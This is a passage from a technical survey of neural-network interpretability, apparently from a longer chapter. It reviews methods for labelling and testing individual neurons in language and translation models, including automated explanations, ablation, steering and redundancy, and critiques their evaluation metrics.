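Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated the step of turning a neuron's top examples into a rule. They ran their method on all 18,432 feed-forward neurons of a small transformer, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. For each neuron, they had the 20 texts that activated it most, each 1,024 tokens long. They built the rule from ten and tested it on the other ten.

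The method has four steps:

1. Pruning. The program keeps the token with the highest activation and adds the preceding tokens one at a time, from right to left, until the activation reaches half of its value in the full text.
2. Measuring importance. It replaces each remaining token with a padding token and records the drop. If the activation falls from 8 to 2, the token's importance is $1-2/8=0.75$.
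3. Substitution. A small language model, DistilBERT, proposes replacements for the important tokens. The program runs each new text through the network and keeps it if the activation is still at least half of what it was.
4. Merging. The program combines all the texts into a graph. Each path starts at an activating token and runs backwards through the context it needs, with placeholders where any token will do.

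The graph can then predict activations in new text. Foote and colleagues said that a neuron "fires" when it exceeds half of its maximum activation, and compared the graphs' predictions with two simpler rules. One memorises single tokens that activated the neuron, and the other memorises each token together with the five before it. These are the averages for the first and last layers:

| Layer | Rule | Share of firings predicted (precision) | Share of predictions correct (recall) |
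|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Graph | 84% | 67% |
| 0 | Single tokens | 89% | 45% |
| 0 | Token and five before it | 13% | 97% |
| 5 | Graph | 68% | 38% |
| 5 | Single tokens | 81% | 20% |
| 5 | Token and five before it | 26% | 86% |

The exact contexts nearly always predict a firing correctly when they recur, but they seldom recur. Lists of 5-grams have the same limitation, and predict very little of a unit's other activity until the reader generalises from them. Single tokens predict far too many firings. The graphs fall in between and have the best F1 score in every layer, though they get worse with depth. Foote and colleagues attribute this decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract patterns, which ten examples can't cover.

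The recall figures are probably too high for ordinary text, because the ten test texts are also among the 20 that activate the neuron most. Suppose a rule predicts every firing but also makes a false prediction at 1 in 2,000 other tokens. In texts with one firing per 1,000 tokens, about 67% of its predictions are correct. In ordinary text with one firing per 20,000 tokens, it makes ten false predictions for each correct one, so only 9% are correct. *N2G* (2023), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that its tests used only the text that most activates each neuron and left out weaker activations.

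Some patterns also don't fit a rule made of particular tokens. One neuron responded to almost any token in a repeated sequence, such as the second "ab" in "ab...ab". Its graph contains many unrelated tokens, and a person has to notice that they all come from repetitions. The graph can't predict that the neuron will fire on a repeated phrase if the phrase's tokens aren't in the graph. A graph can, however, separate different patterns that one neuron responds to. Another neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

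### Counting the n-grams behind a neuron

*Neurons in Large Language Models* takes every position at which a neuron is active, not just those with the strongest activations, and counts how many distinct n-grams account for at least 95% of them. The study covers Meta's OPT transformers, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and uses over 5 million tokens of text. For a substantial share of neurons in the early layers of the largest models, just one to five distinct tokens account for at least 95% of the active positions.

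If four words account for 95% of a neuron's activations, a label that lists them has a precision of 95%. But the neuron might not activate on most occurrences of those words. For example, it might activate on *school* only after *high*. The study therefore classifies a neuron as a token detector only if at least 95% of its activations are on tokens that activate it at least 95% of the time they occur.

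The largest model has 5,351 neurons that pass this test in both directions. Most respond to variants of one word, such as *school*, *School* and *schools*, and one responds to *he*, *him* and *himself*. They are a small minority, since a single layer of this model has more than 35,000 neurons. But their labels almost completely describe when they are active, which no list of 20 contexts could establish.

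For a corpus as small as Imaginet's, the test would be less reliable with longer n-grams, because a trigram that occurs once and activates the unit automatically has a recall of 100%. The researcher would have to choose the trigrams from one half of the captions, check them on the other half, and set a minimum number of occurrences.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A label such as "words for food" is easier to read than a graph, but a program needs information about which words are foods to apply it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 both to write descriptions and to apply them. GPT-4 first wrote a short description of a neuron from texts marked with the neuron's activations. Then, given the description and a text without activations, it simulated the neuron by estimating its activation at each token.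 The description's score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the same work, the project covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Human-written descriptions did better than GPT-4's. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring description might fail on unusual text, because it describes only a correlation.

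The method soon became much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimated that its version could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found a weakness in the scores. Each score came from only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". The top texts contain only "2000", so the mistake can affect the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random texts. If $n$ is the fraction of texts that contain it, the probability of this is

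$$1-(1-n)^5\approx 5n.$$

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts does, and the description then gets a perfect score even though half of the years it names don't activate the neuron. The random texts were meant to reveal descriptions that are too broad, but five are far too few when the concept is rare.

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing examples of each description, and they searched a corpus for other text that activated the neuron, counting any activation above zero. The neuron activated on 64% of the sentences that contained the described concept (recall, in the terms used here), and the description applied to 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron (precision).

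The descriptions were based on the strongest activations, but many of the activating sentences in this test presumably produced weaker ones, which may explain why precision was only 50%. The figure also depends on how many activating and non-activating sentences the test included, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary text. In one error, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active in a sentence with *Wednesday* but not in one with *Thursday*. In another, a neuron described as responding to four-digit years was active for *1959* but not for *2003*.

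The F1 score in this test had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. All 300 descriptions had GPT-4 scores above 0.8, so those scores varied little, and they might do better at separating good descriptions from very bad ones. Descriptions paired with random neurons got an F1 of 0, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs, so the descriptions contained information about their neurons.

The problem with top examples persists in work on newer models. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues find in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced tests typically show people only the inputs with the highest activations, and that this makes the results unreliable. A good score also doesn't show that training produced the pattern, because Heap and colleagues obtained similar scores for trained and random transformers.

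### Several meanings, activation ranges and effects on output

If a neuron responds to food and vehicles, the description "food" has poor precision, and someone who reads only the top contexts might not think of "food or vehicles". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that produces five descriptions per neuron. It samples 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and articles before nouns.

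The method scores a description by generating new texts about the concept and computing the probability that one of them activates the neuron more than a control text does, where chance is 0.5. The best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, but the best of five descriptions from other neurons still reached 0.65, because the highest of five scores is usually above average. Averaged over all five descriptions, the scores were 0.65 for the right neuron and 0.52 for others, so the extra descriptions seem much weaker than the best one. The method also makes five clusters even for a neuron with one meaning, and it ignores the lower 99% of the neuron's activation range.

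In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined the full range of neurons' activations on news stories in four categories. They found that the activations for each category roughly followed a bell curve, and that in the neurons most relevant to a category, these curves had different centres and limited overlap. For one neuron of Llama 3.2 3B, stories near the middle of the range were about takeovers and company earnings, while stories near the top mixed business with technology, such as software sales. A label based on its top contexts would probably have been "technology companies".

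Haider and colleagues give each concept a range of activations, from 2.5 standard deviations below its mean to 2.5 above. If the activations follow a bell curve, this range includes nearly 99% of the concept's occurrences, so recall is high, but precision can be low. Suppose two equally common concepts have the same standard deviation and means two standard deviations apart. The range for one then also includes about 69% of the other's occurrences, and only 59% of the activations in the range belong to the right concept. The ranges in Llama seem to overlap a good deal. When Haider and colleagues set only the activations in one news category's range to zero, accuracy on the other categories fell by 48 percentage points, compared with 66 when they set all of the neurons' activations to zero.

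A description can also cover a neuron's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition and makes words related to war more likely. Neither the inputs nor the outputs explain the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

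One study compared descriptions based on a feature's top inputs with descriptions based on the words it promotes. For the input test, a language model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the descriptions from top inputs passed, compared with 71.2% of those from promoted words. In the output test, which asked a language model to recognise text generated with the feature turned up, the descriptions from promoted words generally did better. Combining both sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

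The input test is lenient, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly acknowledge. An unrelated description could pass up to about half the time. A description that covers only one of several meanings can pass every time, because the test does not cover activations outside the description.

A Textual unit in Imaginet promotes the words with the largest weights $L_{kj}$. For a Visual unit, a researcher could look for photographs whose image vectors point in the same direction as the unit's column of $V$. Both methods would miss any effect the unit has through other units at later words.

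### Rules for a recurrent unit

The graphs, the n-gram counts and the written descriptions were all tested on transformers. A feed-forward neuron in a transformer computes its activation from scratch at every token, although it can use information about earlier tokens. A GRU unit carries over part of its previous value, so it is harder to say when the unit is "active".

OPT neurons are exactly zero when inactive, but this definition would work badly for a GRU. An Imaginet unit that has risen above zero usually stays above zero for the rest of the caption, even if it responds to nothing else. The researcher has to choose a threshold, and the leftover activation then affects the scores. For the invented food unit and "a plate of broccoli and carrots with rice", the label "food" scores as follows:

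| Threshold | Tokens at or above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | carrots, rice | 100% | 67% |
| 0.5 | broccoli, carrots, rice | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | broccoli, carrots, with, rice | 75% | 100% |
| 0.2 | broccoli, and, carrots, with, rice | 60% | 100% |

The lower precision at 0.3 doesn't mean that the unit responds to *with*. One solution is to predict the unit's candidate value, or the change in its activation at each word, instead of the activation itself. Another is to base each prediction partly on the previous one. A rule that halves its previous prediction at every word and adds 0.5 at each food noun would predict this unit's activations perfectly. For a trained unit, the researcher could estimate the decay rate from half the captions and measure the correlation on the rest. Tanh units would also need a separate rule for strongly negative activations.

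Predicting a long-range unit's activity requires a rule that reads the whole prefix. Foote and colleagues found a transformer neuron that responds to "category: reptiles" at varying distances after an earlier "idae", as in *Gekkonidae*. Their drawing of the graph omits the distance, but the version that makes predictions has one placeholder for each skipped token. For the quotation cell of Karpathy and colleagues, such a graph would need a separate path for each distance from the opening mark. It would also keep predicting activity after the quotation closed, because a placeholder matches any token, including a closing mark. A two-state rule that switches on at an opening mark and off at a closing one would do much better.

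The pruning step would be useful for a GRU without modification. It finds a suitable window for each context, so the researcher doesn't have to print three words every time. For the food unit at *rice*, it would stop after one word, because *rice* alone gives 0.5, more than half of 0.656. Results for very short fragments deserve some caution, because the network processes them as though they began a caption.

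Written descriptions can express a dependence on the prefix without an extra mechanism, since a language model can apply "active inside quotation marks" to a long text. But the language model should receive the text from the beginning, because an excerpt that starts inside a quotation lacks the opening mark. It should also estimate each activation before it sees the next word, since the GRU has no access to later words.

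The researcher should compare any rule with one that looks up only the current word, as Foote and colleagues did. All four printed contexts for the preprint's Visual numeral unit end in *two*, so the lookup might predict that unit's activations as well as any description could. If a rule that uses the prefix predicts held-out activations clearly better than the lookup, the unit's activity depends on context in the way the rule describes.

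## Changing a unit to see what the network uses it for

Even if a rule predicts a unit's activations perfectly on new captions, the network may not use them. For example, the label "food" can have perfect precision and recall for a Textual unit that barely affects the predictions because its outgoing weights are all close to zero.

Training can easily leave such idle units behind. A unit responds more strongly to some words by chance before training starts, and training changes its weights only where this lowers the loss. If other units already carry the information that a food word has occurred, using this unit as well, or removing its response to food, would lower the loss very little. A Visual unit can also be idle because it responds too early in the caption. If the pathway predicts the image vector ten words after the unit responds, only about 0.1% of the response remains by then, assuming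 an update gate of 0.5 and no other unit to pass the value on.

The network may use a unit for something narrower than its label suggests. A unit active at food words might help predict *plate*, *with*, or the end of the caption. To find out which, a researcher has to change the unit's value and see what happens to the output.

### How to run the test

1. Write down which predictions should change if the label is right, and which should stay the same.
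2. Choose a new value for the unit, such as zero, its mean, or its value in a different context, and the words at which to impose it.
3. Run the same sentences through the network with and without the change.
4. Measure the predicted effect, and also how much the rest of the output changes.
5. Repeat the experiment with other units, or with random groups of the same size if the test involves a group.

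For example, suppose a Textual unit has an activation of 2 after "broccoli on a", its weight to *plate* is 1, its weights to all other words are 0, and the network gives *plate* a probability of 50%. Fixing the unit at zero for this one prediction lowers the score of *plate* by 2, which multiplies its odds by $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$ and reduces its probability to about 12%. If the unit matters only for food, fixing it at zero should hardly change the probability of *street* after "a car on the".

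The change can last for one word or for the whole sentence. In a GRU, setting a unit to zero at one word also erases the information it stored. In an LSTM, setting only the hidden value to zero leaves the memory cell intact, and the cell can pass its content on again at the next word. The change therefore has to last as long as the network might use the information.

Comparison units are necessary because almost any damage lowers a network's accuracy a little. For a single unit, the researcher can ablate every other unit in turn. For a group of units, there are too many possible comparison groups to try them all, but 1,000 random ones are usually enough. If nine of them do at least as much damage as the chosen group, the p-value is about 0.01. In Imaginet, the comparison units should be active about as often as the chosen one, since fixing a unit at zero has no effect when it is already zero.

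### Two units for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ran probably the clearest experiment of this kind on a recurrent network. They used an existing LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. The model read sentence openings such as "the boy near the cars" and counted as correct if it gave *greets* a higher probability than *greet*. They built 600 sentences from small sets of words for each combination of structure and number. They then ablated all 1,300 units one at a time.

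Two units stood out. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

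No other unit consistently brought accuracy on the difficult sentences close to the 50% expected from guessing. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural and unit 988 only when it was singular. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

The internal values of the two units fit these results. Each unit's input gate lets the subject's number into the memory cell, then mostly blocks the noun between the subject and the verb. The forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb, so the cell keeps its value. The units' outgoing weights also clearly separate singular from plural verb forms. Neither unit would be easy to identify from its top contexts, because a trigram that ends at *cars* contains only the misleading noun, and both units hold their information as negative values.

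The choice of sentences also affected the result. On sentences from a corpus, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 made little difference. If Lakretz and colleagues had tested only those sentences, they might have concluded that the network has a plural unit but no singular one.

Ablating any single unit did little harm to accuracy on sentences like "the boy greets", although the model needs the subject's number there too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988. It did well at first, but after a second noun with a different number it gave almost exactly the reverse answers, because the remaining units had switched to encoding the latest noun's number. Ten of these short-range units had outgoing weights like those of units 776 and 988. Ablating the ten together reduced accuracy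 on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten did (1,000 groups, $p<0.01$). This network therefore stores the subject's number both in two units that carry it over a distance and in a larger group that handles short sentences.

Something must control when the number units store and release their values. Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that encode how deeply a word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure, and found that the activation of unit 1150 rises between the subject and its verb and drops abruptly afterwards. Its weights to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive, and those to their input gates are exceptionally negative, so while it is active it drives them to keep their stored values. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), gives the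 same account.

The evidence for this control comes mostly from the weights. Ablating all the syntax units together hurt agreement across an intervening noun, in most cases significantly more than ablating random groups of units did. But ablating unit 1150 alone did not have the drastic effect of ablating a number unit. A more direct test would be to set unit 1150 to its end-of-clause value in the middle of "the boy near the cars" and check whether unit 988 stops storing the singular.

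Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings recurred when they trained the model with other random starting weights and with different settings, whereas most findings about numbered units come from a single trained network.

### Translation units that several models share

Lakretz and colleagues looked for the units behind a chosen property, whereas Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for important units without choosing a property first. They assumed that separately trained networks would learn similar units for whatever matters most, so they trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Each model translated English into one of five languages or, as a comparison, copied it. They then ranked the encoder units in one model by each unit's highest correlation with any unit in the other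 models.

To test the ranking, they ran the encoder normally and set units to zero before the decoder used them. They then measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's n-grams match those of a reference translation. In an English–Spanish model with 500 encoder units, erasing the 50 highest-ranked units lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by 2 to 3. Comparing against the lowest-ranked units makes the ranking look better than comparing against random units would, since erasing random units would presumably lower the score by an amount somewhere in between.

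The drop in BLEU shows that the shared units matter, but not what the network uses them for. Many of the top units track a word's position in the sentence; for unit 464, position explains 92% of the variance in activation. If the decoder uses this unit for position, removing it should disturb the order or completeness of the translation more than the choice of words. An overall score like BLEU can't distinguish these effects.

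Bau and colleagues came closer to testing labels when they changed units instead of erasing them. They looked for encoder units that predicted the tense of the translated verb, then changed the best one at each verb and translated again. They took the new value from the line through the unit's mean activations for the two tenses, sometimes going beyond either mean. These are their best results for English–Spanish:

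| Change | Units altered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by only about 2 points, so most of the translation stayed intact. However, in 25% of the attempts to change past to present, and 42% of the attempts to change present to past, the altered word no longer corresponded to any tensed word. Bau and colleagues count this as partial success, but damage to the translation could have the same result. They also don't report a success rate for randomly chosen units, which would show how often a translation changes tense after any disturbance.

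They suggest that number and gender were harder to control because more units share them. That is plausible, but altering more than five units did not help. The method may have picked the wrong units, or the decoder may get gender mainly from the noun's identity, which a translator can't change without changing the word.

### Localised and distributed properties

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of choosing units in both translation models and LSTM language models. One is the cross-model correlation above. The other is to train a linear classifier to predict a linguistic property from the activations, then choose the units with the largest weights.

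Cross-model correlation again identified units that the networks depend on. In the translation models, ablating the top 50 units (2.5% of the total) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. In the language models, ablating the top units first also raised perplexity much more than ablating the bottom units first.

Dalvi and colleagues estimated how many units share a property by counting those that make up a quarter of the classifier's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen units, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and the months of the year only a couple. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes a similar contrast in transformers, where many neurons share information about verbs and a few hold most of the information about interjections. The counts may partly reflect the size of the category,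 because a classifier needs fewer clues to recognise one of twelve months than one of thousands of nouns, however the network stores them.

A further experiment shows how much the answer depends on the test. Dalvi and colleagues kept only 10% of the units and measured how well the classifier identified English parts of speech, either with its existing weights or after retraining on the units that were left:

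| Model | Units kept | Existing weights | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | All | 93.5% | – |
| Translation | Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Translation | Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Language model | All | 92.9% | – |
| Language model | Top 10% | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Language model | Bottom 10% | 18.4% | 62.4% |

The part-of-speech classifier using only the translation model's bottom units is 15.8% accurate with its existing weights and 80.6% accurate after retraining. The first figure measures how much the original classifier relied on those units, and the second measures how much information they contain. Choosing each word's most frequent part of speech would give 91.6%, though, so the retrained classifier may be recovering little more than clues to the word itself.

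Localised and distributed coding are therefore matters of degree, and a network can use both for one property, as the LSTM studied by Lakretz and colleagues does for grammatical number. Single units are also not always the best parts of a network to analyse. Bau and colleagues also compared models using weighted combinations of units, and removing just five of these combinations lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points.

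### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, described what became the best-known single unit in a recurrent language model. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on over 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly one character. Classifiers trained on the network's final state gave one unit an unusually large weight. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

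Radford and colleagues then had the model write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1. The printed samples mostly have the expected sentiment. One written with the unit at 1 begins "Best hammock ever!", and one written with it at −1 includes "A waste of time and money". The negative samples are less consistent, and one opens with "Great little item". They suggest this is because the training data contain more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

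The same imbalance makes the positive samples weaker evidence, since the unaltered model would presumably write mostly positive reviews anyway. The negative samples are more convincing because they go against this tendency. Radford and colleagues did not count how many reviews had the intended sentiment or hold other units at fixed values for comparison, so their experiment shows that the unit can influence the text, but not how strongly or selectively.

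Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the unit is. They used the original model's weights and trained new classifiers with and without it on four sets of reviews:

| Features | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
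| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

SST, MR and IMDB contain film reviews and CR contains customer reviews. Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points and slightly raised it on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most classifiers trained on these sets beat the sentiment unit on SST. They concluded that a meaningful amount of sentiment information lies outside the unit, whereas Radford and colleagues had suggested that the unit held nearly all of it.

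Both sets of figures make sense if the information is redundant. The unit alone is almost enough to classify long film reviews, but the network can do without it because the other units together carry much of the same information. Comparing it with 100 random units is also a bit unfair, since a single unit that comes near their accuracy is still unusual.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's features but left it in the language model. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the steering experiment or show how much the model relies on the unit when it predicts text. To measure this, a researcher could fix the unit at its average value while the model continues half-written reviews, and count how often a complaint turns into praise. If this happened no more often than after fixing other units, the model would have other ways of keeping the sentiment consistent.

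Their reproduction of the model also developed a sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign. This makes it less likely that the original unit was a fluke of one training run. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) later found sentiment spread over more components in GPT-2 small, a transformer. Several neurons write to a shared sentiment direction, including one that responds to negative words after a contraction of *not*. In such a network, it would be better to change the direction than any one of its neurons.

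### Units in caption generators

There is much less evidence for models that describe images or video. In *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information* (2017), Dong, Su and colleagues come closest to changing single units. Their network captions short YouTube clips, using an LSTM encoder to turn the frames into vectors and an LSTM decoder to write the caption. They extracted 100 topics, such as dogs or dancing, from human descriptions of the clips. They then added a term to the training loss that is lower when a small extra network can predict the topics from the encoder's units.

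To label the units, they set each one to zero and looked for the largest drop in a topic's predicted score. This ablation measures the effect on the topic predictor, not on the caption. A unit could be essential for predicting "dog" but make no difference to whether the decoder writes the word.

Dong and colleagues took 20 video clips with poor captions and split each in half. For the first half, they named a topic missing from the caption, raised the values of the units they had matched to it, and retrained the encoder to produce the raised values. Captions for the second half improved in 17 of the 20 cases. For one clip, the missing topic was "polar bear", and the new caption mentioned the animal. However, they retrained and tested on halves of the same clip, and they did not try raising random units by the same amount. The retraining also changed the weights, so the improvement can't be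 attributed to the chosen units alone. These units also have no n-gram contexts, because they belong to the video encoder, whose inputs are frames.

Two other studies intervene on captioners more coarsely, and neither tests a label for a single unit. Li, Zhang and Rudzicz (2018), in *Dropout during inference as a model for neurological degeneration*, set random groups of units to zero in an LSTM image captioner to imitate brain damage. The word frequencies in its captions were closest to those of the training captions at a moderate dropout of 0.4. *Learning to Collocate Visual-Linguistic Neural Modules for Image Captioning* (2022) cuts off whole modules and counts how many words of the corresponding type remain in the captions.

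The closest recent work is on models that answer questions about images. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies groups of neurons that respond to material from one of 25 cultures and masks them in three models. Masking a culture's neurons lowered accuracy for that culture but mostly not for the others, and masking random neurons had little effect. The masked models still generally answered in the required multiple-choice format, which suggests that masking had not damaged them broadly. The study masks groups of neurons in large transformers, but the same design would suit a recurrent captioner equally well.

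Kádár and colleagues did not ablate Imaginet's units, though the experiment would take little compute. With one caption for each of the 5,000 photographs, ablating all 1,024 Visual units in turn takes about five million short runs. If the teddy-bear unit is labelled correctly, fixing it at zero should impair the pathway's retrieval of teddy-bear pictures more than fixing most other units at zero would. It should have little effect on the retrieval of train pictures.

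### When other units compensate

The main danger in ablating one unit at a time is mistaking a redundant unit for an irrelevant one. If either of two food units is enough to saturate a third unit, removing one food unit changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the whole effect. Redundancy also appears in the short sentences of Lakretz and colleagues, where the number units seem unimportant until several are removed at once. But the LSTM has 844,350 pairs of units and far more groups of ten, so it helps to narrow down the candidates first, as Lakretz and colleagues did when they used outgoing weights to choose the short-range units.

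Redundancy can be much greater than this. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, set units to zero in a multilingual version of BERT, which has 768 units per layer. In most cases they could remove about 400 units from layer 2, or 200 to 300 from layers 7 and 12, without changing the words it predicted. BERT could see each word it had to predict, though, so its task was closer to copying than to guessing the next word. A recurrent language model is probably less redundant.

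*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), which examines how Llama 3 8B spells words letter by letter, also offers compensation as an explanation. Ablating the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter reduced accuracy only a little, but ablating those for later letters reduced it more. The paper suggests that the later-letter neurons use context to make up for the loss of the earlier ones. The model may instead store the first letters somewhere else. If compensation is the reason, ablating both groups together should reduce accuracy on the first letters more than the separate results would predict.

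### Values the unit never takes

Steering has the opposite weakness, because a large enough change can produce an effect that the unit never has in normal use. A standard LSTM's hidden values stay between −1 and 1. In examples of changing tense, Bau and colleagues set a unit to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, values the decoder had never received in training. The decoder's response shows that the unit's outgoing weights can push a translation towards the present tense, but not that the unit's usual small variations decide the tense.

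Their number example shows the effect of moving the value away from normal. With the chosen unit at 0, the model translated "The interested parties" into the correct Spanish plural, *Las partes interesadas*. At 0.125 it produced the correct singular, *La parte interesada*. At 0.5 it produced *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense. So even values inside the possible range can be too extreme for a particular unit or context.

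Zero isn't always a neutral value either. In another of their examples, setting a tense unit to 0 changed a Spanish verb from past to present. The decoder seems to have treated 0 as meaning present, not as an absence of tense information. Zero is still a common choice. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, uses it to test whether neurons have a causal effect. Zero suits Imaginet's units better than most because they are often at 0 anyway.

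A safer option is to copy the unit's value from a matching sentence. To test unit 988, a researcher could record its value after "the boys near the cars" and impose it on "the boy near the cars". If the model then gives *greet* a higher probability than *greets*, a value from ordinary text was enough to change the verb. The combination of values may still be unusual, because the other units continue to reflect a singular subject, but the network does produce each value individually.

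### Units that reveal a property and units that affect it

Researchers often choose units by how well they predict a property. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) reports that the most common way to evaluate such a choice is to train a classifier on the chosen neurons, which also measures prediction. Dalvi and colleagues had already found that prediction can miss the units the network relies on most. In their experiments, ablating the units that best predicted parts of speech hurt translation less than ablating those with the highest cross-model correlations, although more than ablating those with the lowest.

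Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking BERT's units for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. The first uses the weights of a linear classifier. The second repeatedly adds the unit that most improves a classifier based on Gaussian distributions. The third, called Probeless, uses no classifier and ranks units by the difference between their mean values for, say, masculine and feminine words.

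For small sets of units, the bell-curve ranking was the best at predicting a property, but it was usually the worst at producing the intended change in BERT's output, such as *makes* becoming *made*, when the units were changed. Each selected unit was moved in the direction of the other category's mean, by up to eight times the difference between the two means. For Spanish gender in layer 2, the intended change reached 37% of words with 50 units from Probeless, 29% with 50 from the linear classifier, and 25% with 80 from the bell-curve method.

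The comparison favours Probeless because Probeless selects the units with the largest differences between means, and the intervention moves each unit in proportion to that difference, so its units move furthest. A fairer comparison would move every set of units by the same total distance. The bell-curve method's fall from first place to last is harder to explain this way, since the linear ranking also lacked this advantage and usually did better than the bell-curve method.

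The type of intervention mattered even more than the ranking. Moving the 50 Probeless units for Spanish gender made BERT predict a wrong word 49% of the time, including the 37% with the intended change. Setting the same units to zero caused errors in only 1% of cases, none of them the intended change. A researcher who had tried only zero would have concluded that BERT doesn't use these units for gender. The large shift might exaggerate how much BERT uses them, because it goes far beyond the usual difference.

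Changing a unit can even have the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identifies neurons associated with literary prose in a language model and ablates increasing numbers of them. Removing one neuron lowered a score for literary style by 13.4%, as expected, but removing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997. The paper suggests that the neurons may interfere with literary writing, in which case they could be active during literary passages because they suppress the style. The score might also have risen because of some side effect of the damage. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer and having people read the resulting text would help distinguish these explanations.
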